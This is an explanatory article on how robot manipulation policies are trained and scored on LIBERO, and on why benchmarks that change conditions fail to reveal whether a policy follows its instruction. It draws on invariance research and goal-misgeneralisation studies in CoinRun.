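# Robustness and generalisation in embodied AI: doing the same task under changed conditions and a different task when asked

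## How a robot policy is trained, instructed and scored

A robot policy is a learned function that maps what a robot senses, and usually an instruction in words, to the robot's next movements. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of simulated household tasks that researchers now routinely use to test such policies. One scene is a living room with alphabet soup, tomato sauce, butter, milk, orange juice and a basket. Suppose the instruction is to put the soup in the basket. If someone dims the light, the task is still the same, so the arm should go to the same can by much the same path. If someone asks for the tomato sauce instead, almost every movement should change, even though the image is the same.

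A policy is robust if it keeps succeeding under condition changes, such as dimmer light. A goal change, such as asking for the sauce instead of the soup, requires task adaptation, which means selecting and completing a different behaviour. A layout change, such as moving the soup to the far side of the table, also requires task adaptation because the goal stays the same but the old movements no longer reach the soup. A policy could be very robust and still reach for the soup when someone asks for the sauce. Ordinary scores are poor at revealing this failure because of how researchers train policies and define success.

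### Learning from demonstrations

Most current manipulation policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the state of the arm and the commands. A successful recording is called a demonstration. LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations for each task, made by human operators with a 3D mouse.

The simplest training method is behavioural cloning. The policy is written as p(a | o, l), the probability of an action a given an observation o and an instruction l. For each recorded moment, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the human's action more probable, or to shrink the gap between the predicted and recorded actions. The objective measures only how well the policy matches the recorded actions, so using any input feature that predicts them will reduce the error, whether it is the word "soup" or the arrangement of cartons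 on the table.

Researchers judge policies by running them, because a low training error does not guarantee a working robot. Liu and colleagues compared several training methods and found that the one with the lowest error sometimes had poor success rates, while another with a higher error did better. A small mistake takes the arm to a position that no demonstration covers, where the next mistake is likely to be larger, and the errors compound.

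A policy usually runs under closed-loop control, in which the robot takes an image, computes a movement, carries it out and takes another image. In LIBERO an action is seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it. Computing one action at a time can be too slow. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* that OpenVLA, a widely used policy, produces three to five actions per second, while two-armed robots doing dexterous work need 25 to 50 or more. They increased the speed partly by having the policy predict a short sequence of future actions together, called an action chunk. In LIBERO their policy predicts eight actions, and the robot performs all eight before the policy uses another image. On a physical two-armed robot they used chunks of 25 actions at 25 per second, so the arms moved for a second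 without visual correction. Together with a faster way of generating actions, chunking raised OpenVLA's average LIBERO score by about 14 percentage points, so in that simulator the benefits evidently outweighed the loss of feedback.

Developers normally train a policy in two stages. They pretrain it on a very large, mixed collection of data, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of demonstrations from the robot and tasks of interest. OpenVLA's developers pretrained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it on at most 500 for each group of ten LIBERO tasks. They describe fine-tuning as crucial because pretrained policies struggle on robot set-ups that were not in their training data. Because of fine-tuning, a policy scored on LIBERO has normally already been trained on the tasks in the test.

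### Vision-language-action and world-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, describe the three usual parts of a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, roughly one for each patch of the image. A projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image patches and the words of the instruction together. In OpenVLA, the vision encoder has 600 million parameters and the language model has 7 billion.

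VLA models produce movements in different ways. OpenVLA divides the range of each of the seven numbers in an action into 256 bins and predicts a bin for each number in turn, as a language model predicts words. Other models add a second network, called an action expert, that produces continuous movements from the vision-language model's internal representations. Many action experts start from random noise and refine it over several steps into a smooth action chunk, using diffusion or a related method called flow matching.

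The instruction is a small part of a robot policy's input. OpenVLA receives 256 patch vectors from one camera view, while an instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket" adds only 11 words. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Vision Overrides Language* that this imbalance can leave the words with too little influence on the action. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the number of inputs alone how much each one matters.

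World-action models learn to predict how a scene will look as well as which actions to take, and researchers often build them on a pretrained video generator. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast-WAM* that researchers use this approach because standard VLA pretraining relies largely on still images with text, which teach little about how a scene changes when something acts on it. In the common imagine-then-execute design, the model first generates future video v from the observation o and instruction l, then chooses actions a to match. The action probability p(a | o, l) is then p(v | o, l) × p(a | o, l, v), summed over the possible future videos.

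Yuan and colleagues tested whether a robot needs to generate video while it runs, which is slow. Their model, FastWAM, learns video prediction during training but skips it at run time. It took 190 milliseconds per decision, against 810 for a variant that generated the video first. On LIBERO it succeeded in 97.6% of trials, close to the 98.0% and 98.5% of two variants that predicted future video at run time. A version that started from the same pretrained video generator but dropped video prediction from its training on the robot tasks reached 93.5%. The benefit of video prediction seems to come mostly from training. So a world-action model need not generate video before acting, and at run time FastWAM has the same interface as a VLA model, taking images and an instruction as input and producing actions.

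A few model families account for most of the experiments:

- **OpenVLA**, which *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced, is an open-source VLA model with 7 billion parameters.
- **OpenVLA-OFT** is Kim and colleagues' faster version of it, with action chunks and continuous actions.
- **π0 and π0.5** are VLA models from the company Physical Intelligence that generate actions by flow matching; π0.5 adds pretraining on a mixture of robot and non-robot data.
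- **GR00T** is NVIDIA's VLA family for humanoid and other robots, which pairs a vision-language module with a diffusion action module, as *GR00T N1* (2025) sets out.
- **LingBot-VA**, from *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), is a world-action model that interleaves video prediction with action and keeps taking in real camera images; *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) presents a second version, pretrained from scratch instead of adapted from an existing video generator.
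- **FastWAM** is Yuan and colleagues' world-action model without run-time imagination.

### The LIBERO benchmark

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot must learn tasks one after another without forgetting the early ones. Each of its 130 tasks is defined by a short file that lists the objects, their starting regions and a success predicate, the rule that decides whether the robot has done the task. Predicates combine simple statements such as In(A, B), On(A, B) or Open(X). For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the drawer must be open and the bowl inside, and the trial ends as soon as both are true. The rule depends only on the state of the objects. If the task is to put soup in the basket, a policy that does so succeeds even if it never used the instruction.

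Robot-learning papers mostly report four groups of ten tasks, called suites:

- **Spatial.** Every task is to put a bowl on a plate. Two identical bowls are present, and only their positions tell them apart.
- **Object.** Every task is to pick up one particular item and place it in the basket.
- **Goal.** All ten tasks use the same objects in the same fixed arrangement, and only the goal differs.
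- **Long.** Each task has several stages.

The suite names describe how the ten tasks in each suite differ from one another, which made sense when a robot had to learn them in sequence. Researchers now usually fine-tune a policy on all ten tasks in a suite, or on all forty across the suites, and then test it on the same tasks. A high score on Object therefore does not show that a policy can handle new objects.

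Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test uses the same instruction, surroundings, set of objects and success predicate as the training. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. The usual protocol is 50 trials per task, which makes 500 per suite and 2,000 across all four, although Liu and colleagues originally ran 20 per task. Some teams train a separate policy for each suite, and others train one for all four. Kim and colleagues tested versions of their policies saved every 50,000 training steps and reported the best, which probably raises the scores slightly.

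How much a score reveals about a policy's use of language depends on the suite. In Goal, ten tasks share one starting scene, so the policy needs the instruction to determine whether to open a drawer or move a bowl. In the other usual suites, the scene largely reveals the task. Each of the ten Object scenes contains six items, but the training data pair each scene with only one of them. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, point out that such pairing lets a policy infer the demonstrated behaviour without working out what the instruction requests. If one arrangement of cartons always went with soup in training, for example, the policy can use the arrangement as a scene shortcut instead of relying on the word. The living-room scene described at the start is different because LIBERO pairs it with five single-item basket tasks, but those belong to a pool of 90 short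 tasks outside the four usual suites.

Leading policies now average well above 90% on these suites. The percentage scores below come from Kim and colleagues (first three rows), Jiang and colleagues (GR00T N1.7, a later version of GR00T N1) and Yuan and colleagues (the rest).

| Policy | Average | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 79.2 | 84.7 | 88.4 | 53.7 |
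| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 85.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 98.5 | 94.4 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 |
| FastWAM | 97.6 | 97.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 97.2 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 98.5 |

Differences of a point or so deserve little weight because, if the trials are independent, chance alone can move a score of 97% on 500 trials by about 1.5 points either way. The high Goal scores show that these policies use the instruction to choose among ten tasks they have practised in one scene. They don't show how the policies respond when a familiar scene comes with a request that the training data never paired with it.

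### Success, grounding and the original target

Three rates help describe trials in which the instruction has changed. The success rate is the share of trials that satisfy the success predicate. The grounding rate, which Fang and colleagues introduced, is the share in which the gripper touches the object named in the current instruction, whether or not the policy completes the task. The original-target rate is the share in which the policy reaches for the object named in the old instruction after receiving a new one.

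In a hypothetical example, a policy has learned to put the soup in the basket in a particular scene, and a researcher then asks it ten times for the tomato sauce instead.

| What happens | Trials | Success | Grounding | Original target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sauce ends up in the basket | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| The gripper closes on the sauce and drops it | 1 | no | yes | no |
| The gripper lifts the soup, drops it on the table, then touches the sauce as time runs out | 1 | no | yes | yes |
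| The soup ends up in the basket | 5 | no | no | yes |
| **Rate** | **10** | **30%** | **50%** | **60%** |

The grounding and original-target rates add up to 110% because the gripper went for both objects in one trial. Success was 30%, lower than the 50% grounding rate, because of handling failures in two trials where the gripper reached the sauce but didn't complete the task. A success rate alone would group those two trials with the five in which the soup went into the basket, although the two kinds of failure probably need quite different remedies. Better grasping might fix the dropped sauce, but it wouldn't stop the policy from choosing the soup when asked for the sauce.

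The success rate also depends on which task's success predicate the researcher applies. In the same ten trials, the policy succeeds 30% of the time when scored against the new request and 50% when scored against the old one. Both numbers can be useful, and Fang and colleagues report them as "faithful" and "biased" respectively. But a success rate measured after a change of instruction can't be interpreted without knowing which task it refers to.

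Studies also differ in what they count as going after an object. Fang and colleagues require contact with it, while Jiang and colleagues count a committed approach or an attempt to manipulate it, which an arm can make without touching anything, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Tests on physical robots also commonly use only ten trials, which is too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a policy has a 50% chance of reaching the right object on each trial, it will succeed between two and eight times out of ten in about 98% of such tests.

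In a standard LIBERO trial, the instruction is the one paired with the scene in the training data, so it names the object that policies learn to pick up in that scene, such as a can of soup. A policy that follows the instruction and one that has only learned the scene will both reach for that object and score well.

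## Formal accounts of the difference, and why demonstrations may not reveal it

To tell a policy that follows the instruction from one that has only learned the scene, a researcher has to change the trial, but many changes won't help. Both policies should still reach for the soup if the light is dimmer or the request is reworded as "put the can of soup into the basket". A formal description of the task makes it easier to see which changes can separate the two policies.

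### What each change alters

Zhou and colleagues write a task as (l, e, G), where l is the instruction, e is the environment and G is the success predicate, which equals 1 when the state of the scene satisfies the request and 0 otherwise. The environment e = (W, O, R₀) consists of the visual surroundings W (such as background and lighting), the set of objects O and their starting arrangement R₀. A policy's score on the task is the probability that G equals 1 at some moment before time runs out.

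| Change to "put the soup in the basket" | Instruction l | Environment e | Predicate G | Required behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light | same | W changes | same | same |
| A different colour of can | same | O changes | same | same |
| The same request in other words | changes | same | same | same |
| The soup on the far side of the table | same | R₀ changes | same | changes |
| A request for the tomato sauce | changes | same | changes | changes |

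Knowing which input changed is not enough to predict what the robot should do. Rewording the request and asking for the sauce both change the instruction, and dimming the light and moving the can both change the image. The last column needs its own test.

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) provide one in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. Their taxonomy, ★-Gen, classifies changes to a base task. A change is visual if the robot's initial images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert policy, meaning one that reliably succeeds, would act differently. A change can be any combination of these, which gives seven categories, and Gao and colleagues sort 22 more specific types of change into them. Dimmer light is only visual, the moved can is visual and behavioural, and the request for sauce is semantic and behavioural.

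Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, reduce the behavioural question to a single number. Let a*(s, l) be the action that the scene s and instruction l require, including the target, the goal and where they are in space. If a change turns (s, l) into (s′, l′), then

Δa = 1 if a*(s′, l′) ≠ a*(s, l), and Δa = 0 otherwise.

Chen and colleagues call changes with Δa = 0 nuisance changes and those with Δa = 1 counterfactual changes. Their definition of a* leaves out incidental differences in how the arm carries out the movement. Without that exception, nearly every change would count as behavioural, because an expert would adjust its movements slightly if the can moved by a millimetre. But they don't specify how large a difference can be and still count as incidental, so the boundary is a matter of degree.

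Combining Δa with the success predicate gives the three kinds of change in the previous section. A condition change keeps G and has Δa = 0, a layout change keeps G but has Δa = 1, and a goal change alters both l and G and has Δa = 1. Layout and goal changes need separate tests because a policy could pass one and fail the other. A policy that locates cans well but ignores the instruction would still find the soup after it was moved, but would also deliver soup when asked for sauce. Another policy might switch correctly between soup and sauce only when both were in their usual places.

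A goal change is a fair test only if the instruction l and the goal predicate G change together. Zhou and colleagues' formula for a changed task replaces G but not l. Read literally, it describes a trial in which the policy is asked for soup but scored on sauce. Chen and colleagues report that the released LIBERO-PRO code had this effect. It read the instruction from a file name, so the policy received the original request but was scored on the new task, and would have failed even if it had followed its instruction perfectly.

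### Hard cases

Moving the camera changes almost every pixel but not the can's position relative to the robot, so Gao and colleagues treat viewpoint as purely visual. As long as a policy's actions describe movements in the robot's own coordinates, Δa is 0 and the moved camera is a condition change. It may still be harder to handle than many layout changes, because a policy that has learned to match image positions to table positions now has to match them differently. The division sorts changes by what they require of the robot, which is a poor guide to their difficulty.

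When an object moves, it matters which object it is and how far it moved. If the soup moves, the arm has to go somewhere else. ★-Gen counts moving a carton of milk that plays no part in the task as a visual change only, unless the carton is now in the way and the arm has to go around it. The ordinary LIBERO test already shifts objects by amounts too small to see, and it would be odd to describe coping with such shifts as task adaptation.

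The amount of rewording in an instruction is a poor guide to the kind of change. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, "pick up carrot" becomes "pick up object in sink". If the carrot is the object in the sink, the required movement is the same, although the policy has to work out a spatial relation to identify the carrot. In another, "put carrot on plate" becomes "put carrot in sink", which is a goal change because the carrot has to end up somewhere else. ★-Gen also has a semantic category for requests such as "hand me something I can use to clean up this mess", where the wording is completely different but the right behaviour may be the same.

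A new object of the same kind is the hardest case to classify. A can of a different colour needs the same grasp, but a much wider can needs a different one, so ★-Gen lists changes of size and shape as behavioural. Zhou and colleagues, however, group size with colour and texture as attributes that can vary without affecting the task. Chen and colleagues treat that whole group as nuisance changes, noting only that the familiar action "can remain valid". A much heavier can is harder still to classify, because it needs a firmer grip but a robot cannot tell this from the image or the instruction. Neither the wide can nor the heavy one fits naturally into the division between condition, layout and goal changes, because both require different behaviour while the goal and the arrangement stay the same. The case is clearer when the new object also has a new name, as when a request for a carrot becomes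 a request for a zucchini, because the goal has then changed.

### Different uses of the same words

Researchers differ on which changes count as tests of robustness. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) presents a robustness benchmark whose changes all preserve the task's objective and success criterion. This excludes goal changes but allows layout changes, such as moving the soup. Chen and colleagues exclude layout changes too. They group swapping two objects' positions with changing the request, because both require a different action.

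The choice affects how to read an average. In LIBERO-Pro2.0's tests with changes made before the robot starts, the world-action model LingBot-VA succeeded in 97.1% of trials with reworded instructions and 52.2% of those in a category that includes moved objects. Its average over all such changes was 68.7%. The average fairly summarises the benchmark, but someone who took "robustness" to mean coping with new lighting and wording would misread it.

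The word "generalization" is no more settled. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* uses it for changes made before the trial and "adaptation" for changes made while the robot is moving, so a displaced can could fall under either word, depending on when it was moved. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) defines generalization as the ability to perform basic operations stably under environmental perturbations, and treats following instructions as a separate ability called language understanding. A policy could do well on X2Real's generalization tasks and still bring the soup when asked for the sauce. Gao and colleagues use the word for all of these changes, including new requests. Two papers can therefore both report that a policy generalises after testing almost entirely different things.

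### When ignoring a change is the mistake

A function is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. Invariance is roughly what a robot needs when conditions change, but it is a failure when the layout or goal changes. The idea that a model can be too invariant, as well as too sensitive, comes from work on image classifiers and language models.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) compares a classifier with an oracle o, such as a person, who assigns the correct label o(x) to each image x. It calls a change Δx a nuisance if o(x + Δx) = o(x) and semantic if the labels differ. Replacing the label with the required action gives Δa. A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes under a nuisance change, and too invariant if its answer stays the same under a semantic one.

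Jacobsen and colleagues looked for excessive invariance by building a classifier that can run backwards, from its final internal representation to an image. Part of the representation holds the class scores, which determine the answer, and the other part holds everything else. They combined the class scores from one image with everything else from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 classes. An attack on a standard network, which can't run backwards, produced the same kind of failure. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this failure to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for extracting enough information to predict the training labels. Once a few features are enough for that, nothing in the objective encourages the network to use the rest.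 A robot policy trained by behavioural cloning is in a similar position.

Training a model to avoid one kind of error can make the other worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested classifiers of handwritten digits that other researchers had made robust to small changes in pixel values. One came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 in each pixel could alter its answer. Tramèr and colleagues then made changes within that limit that led human labellers to see a different digit. The classifier agreed with the humans on 60% of the images produced by an automated method and on 12% of those made by hand. It erred because it kept its original answer, as guaranteed, when the correct answer had changed. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance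 caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, likewise reports that classifiers trained to be robust to small pixel changes were more vulnerable to such images than undefended ones.

The trade-off arises because pixel distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues changed a 3 into a 5 by altering only 20 pixels. They also prove that building a distance measure under which images of the same class are always closer than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. The same problem occurs in robot scenes, where dimming the light alters nearly every pixel without changing the task, but swapping two similar cans changes where the arm should go while altering only a few small patches.

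Tramèr and colleagues experimented with bounded pixel changes to handwritten digits, and they suggest that adding suitable varied examples to the training data might reduce both kinds of error. It therefore doesn't follow that training a robot under varied lighting will make it disregard words. The results do show that robustness, even when proved mathematically, is no evidence of responsiveness.

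Testing for both requires two kinds of test, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), the paper that introduced the CheckList method for testing language models, calls invariance tests and directional expectation tests. In an invariance test, the tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer and checks that the prediction stays the same. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should alter the answer in a particular way and checks that the prediction changes that way. Both adapt metamorphic testing from software engineering, where a tester checks the relation between two outputs without needing to know the correct value of either.

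For a robot, dimming the light is an invariance test, while asking for the sauce is a directional test, which it passes only if its behaviour changes in the right way. Checking that a new instruction changes the behaviour isn't enough, because a policy that reaches for the butter when someone asks for sauce would pass that check.

### Why different policies can fit the same demonstrations

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which doing well on the test conflicts with the desired behaviour. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had used to mark lesions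 they considered cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so a classifier had to use it to get the best score. The standard LIBERO test involves no such conflict, because following the instruction also earns a high score.

Models trained in the same way should share the same defect when the failure is structural, but they can differ when the cause is underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and found that models with equal test scores behaved differently under targeted stress tests. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction. It suggests that a result from one trained robot policy may not hold for another with the same design and data. They also found that pushing a model toward the desired behaviour need not lower its ordinary test score,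 which offers some hope for robot policies.

Chen and colleagues use conditional entropy to describe when robot demonstrations leave the choice open. Let T be the task and x a cue, such as the scene s or the instruction l. Then

H(T | x) = −Σₓ p(x) Σ_T p(T | x) log₂ p(T | x)

measures how uncertain the task remains once the cue is known. It is zero if the cue always identifies the task. In LIBERO's Object suite, where the training data pair each scene with one item, H(T | s) and H(T | l) are both about zero. In the Goal suite, ten equally common tasks share a scene, so H(T | s) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while H(T | l) is still about zero.

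A low H(T | l) is harmless in itself, because an instruction should identify the task. It becomes a problem when each instruction also comes with nearly the same movement every time. The policy can then associate the instruction with that movement without learning to locate the object the instruction names.

Chen and colleagues contrast two idealised policies to make this precise. A grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to, r(l), locates it in the current scene with a function g, and chooses its action from the result:

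π(a | g(s, r(l))).

An instruction-lookup policy finds the demonstrated instruction most similar to the current one, k(l), and performs the movements that went with it:

π(a | k(l)).

A scene shortcut works the other way around, choosing its movements by the most similar familiar scene.

The lookup policy can satisfy the training objective of the models Chen and colleagues tested, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both use flow matching, which mixes a recorded action a with random noise a₀ to give aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta, where t runs from 0 to 1. The network sees this mixture and learns to predict a − a₀, the direction from the noise to the action. Under squared error, the best possible prediction is the average

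E[a − a₀ | aₜ, t, s, l].

If k(l) already nearly determines the recorded movement, this average barely changes when k(l) replaces the pair (s, l). The network can therefore reach a low error without learning how the scene should affect the choice of movement. This means that the objective permits a lookup policy, but not necessarily that training produces one.

Real policies are unlikely to match either ideal exactly. A policy that selects a movement by its instruction may still use the camera to adjust its grasp, and Chen and colleagues report this combination among 381 robot trials that they labelled by hand. Their model also predicts more than one kind of mistake. They use a second indicator, Δk, which equals 1 if a change makes the lookup policy select a different familiar instruction. When two objects swap places, Δk = 0 and Δa = 1, so the policy repeats a movement that no longer works.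 When the request changes, the policy carries out its old task if Δk = 0. If Δk = 1, it is responding to language but may still carry out the wrong task from its training.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot is trained in two scenes, A and B, each with soup, sauce and a basket. In scene A, the soup is at the front left of the table and the sauce is at the front right. In scene B, the soup is at the back left and the sauce is at the back right. The training data consist of 50 demonstrations of putting the soup in the basket in scene A and 50 of putting the sauce in the basket in scene B. In these data, either the scene or the instruction alone is enough to identify the task, so H(T | s) = H(T | l) = 0.

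Suppose two policies handle cans equally well. The grounded policy finds the item named in the instruction. The shortcut policy recognises the scene, then fetches soup in scene A and sauce in scene B whatever the instruction. Each completes 96% of the tasks it attempts in normal light and 90% in dim light. The two policies choose the same can on all 100 demonstrations, so if they also move the same way, their training errors are identical. The table gives their expected scores over 100 trials, half in each scene.

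| Test | Grounded policy | Shortcut policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenes and instructions | 96% | 96% |
| Dimmed light | 90% | 90% |
| Instructions exchanged: success at the new request | 96% | 0% |
| Instructions exchanged: original-target rate | 0% | 100% |

The first two tests can't distinguish the policies, and running more trials wouldn't help. Dimming the light does measure robustness, since both policies lose six points. Exchanging the instructions separates them completely, but averaging the results could obscure that difference. In a benchmark with nine condition changes, each as hard as dim light, and one exchange of instructions, the shortcut policy would average 81% and the grounded policy 90.6%. A reader might mistake this for a modest gap in general ability.

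An instruction-lookup policy would also pass the first two tests and score zero when the instructions are exchanged. Asked for sauce in scene A, it would reach for the back right, where the sauce stood in scene B but where the table is now empty. Its original-target rate would be zero, against 100% for the shortcut policy. Success rates alone would not distinguish this policy, which ignores where objects are, from the shortcut policy, which ignores the instruction.

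A natural remedy is to add crossed demonstrations, which pair each scene with the other scene's request. Suppose we add five demonstrations of sauce in scene A and five of soup in scene B, bringing the total to 110. The scene no longer determines the task, and H(T | s) rises from 0 to about 0.44 bits. The instruction no longer determines the movement either, because "sauce" now goes with a reach to the front right in one scene and the back right in the other. The shortcut policy chooses the wrong can in the 10 crossed demonstrations. On a test with the same mixture, it would succeed about 87% of the time, compared with 96% for the grounded policy.

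Whether a few crossed examples are enough depends on how closely training approaches the best possible result. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar question for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a reward. They call a situation distinguishing if pursuing a proxy (a stand-in for the true goal) can reduce the policy's reward there. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the total lies between 0 and 1, a share α of training situations are distinguishing, and training stops within ε of the best average reward. They prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is still within ε of the best.

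In the worked example α is 10/110, or about 9%. With a single crossed demonstration per scene it would be 2/102, or about 2%. The shortcut would then lower the score by less than two points on a test with the same mixture, a drop that is easy to mistake for chance. The theorem doesn't transfer directly to imitation learning, which minimises a different quantity. It also establishes only that training can fail to rule out a bad policy, not how likely that is.

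A policy could fit the crossed data perfectly without being grounded, because two scenes and two requests give only four combinations, and it could memorise all four. Testing whether it is grounded would require a third scene or cans in new positions.

### The parallel in a video game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. A computer generates the levels, so a player can't succeed by memorising a few of them. But in every level, reaching the right end also means collecting the coin.

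Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels like these and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The distinction resembles the one between a robot that fumbles the sauce and one that neatly delivers the soup.

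The parallel is limited because CoinRun agents receive no instructions and their goal never changes. Moving the coin therefore corresponds to a layout change. Training also gave the agents no information about which of two equally successful goals was intended. A robot asked for the sauce has that information in the request, so its failure is harder to excuse.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the agent had learned instead. Two possibilities were "move right" and "go to the wall", since the coin always stood next to a wall. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. The critic, a separate part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference to those values. Two components of the same trained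 system had therefore learned different proxies.

Later work disagrees somewhat about whether the coin influences the agent. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. Langosco and colleagues used the rate at which their agent would have hit an invisible coin, and found that it hit visible coins slightly more often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a simple program with no perception that always moves right and jumps at random. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, and their standard trained agent did so in 59.13%. Without this baseline, the agent's success rate could look like partial mastery of the goal. They think the agent's better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference, and they observed it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind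 it.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the agent represents the coin. They first let the agent ask an expert for its next move when it was uncertain about its actions. This improved results, but the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall, and asking at random moments worked better. They then trained a separate system on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. When this system received the raw images, it called for help 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received only the agent's internal representation of those images, it called 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without, and it seemed to respond to ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent probably doesn't represent the coin. If so, no method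 that relies on the agent's internal representation to detect unusual situations could have caught the mistake in time.

Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation fell greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and fell further with more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that the coin need not appear everywhere, since an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. However, when Langosco and colleagues widened the region where a piece of cheese, the reward in a maze, could appear, the agent kept using the usual corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. The 2% result is therefore encouraging for anyone thinking of adding a few crossed demonstrations, but a similar share may not be enough in other settings.

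Other remedies need less advance knowledge of what to vary. Armstrong and colleagues had their system compare unlabelled images from the new levels with its training data and produce two candidate goals, in effect "reach the coin" and "reach the right". A person then chose between them. After this single choice and further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's performance in a level and the best possible performance there. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret wherever the coin has moved, so training concentrates on those levels. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret stays within ε of optimal on any mixture of the allowed levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind misgeneralised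 less than standard training, though they still failed in some cases. The approach needs a way to generate levels that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one, and a reliable reward in those levels, but a robot that learns only from recorded demonstrations lacks both.

It is hard to predict which of several possible goals an agent will learn. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. By contrast, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape generally influenced choices more than colour. They trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each, and then offered each agent pairs of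 objects from a set that included new colours and shapes. The choices were also consistent. When the researchers gave each object a single score, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them.

Preferences from the first stage often lasted through the second, even for features that the second target lacked, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result substantially. An agent's behaviour on its final task therefore did not fully show what it would seek when offered a choice. Robot policies are also trained in stages, with pretraining followed by fine-tuning, but Brown and Young's agents were small networks that learned from rewards in simple mazes.

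## Benchmarks that change the conditions and keep the task

Researchers have mostly tested whether robot policies are too sensitive to changed conditions. They take tasks that a policy already does well, change the light, the camera or the wording, and measure how far the success rate falls. If nothing else differs between the two sets of trials, the change must have caused the fall, so this design is good at showing sensitivity to a particular disturbance. It can't show that the instruction determined the behaviour, because a policy that infers the task from the scene can do equally well.

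Benchmarks of this kind are older than the policies discussed here. RobustNav (2021) corrupted the camera images and movements of simulated indoor navigation robots, and The COLOSSEUM (2024) varied the objects, textures, lighting and camera in simulated manipulation tasks. Newer benchmarks also change the instruction, the robot's starting pose and the timing of its control.

### Seven kinds of change

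*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied seven kinds of change to the 40 tasks in LIBERO's usual suites and tested ten policies. It moved the camera that overlooks the table, altered the arm's starting joint angles, used a language model to reword the instructions, varied the light, replaced the textures of the table and walls, and blurred or fogged the images. The seventh change, which the paper calls layout, either added unfamiliar objects or moved the target.

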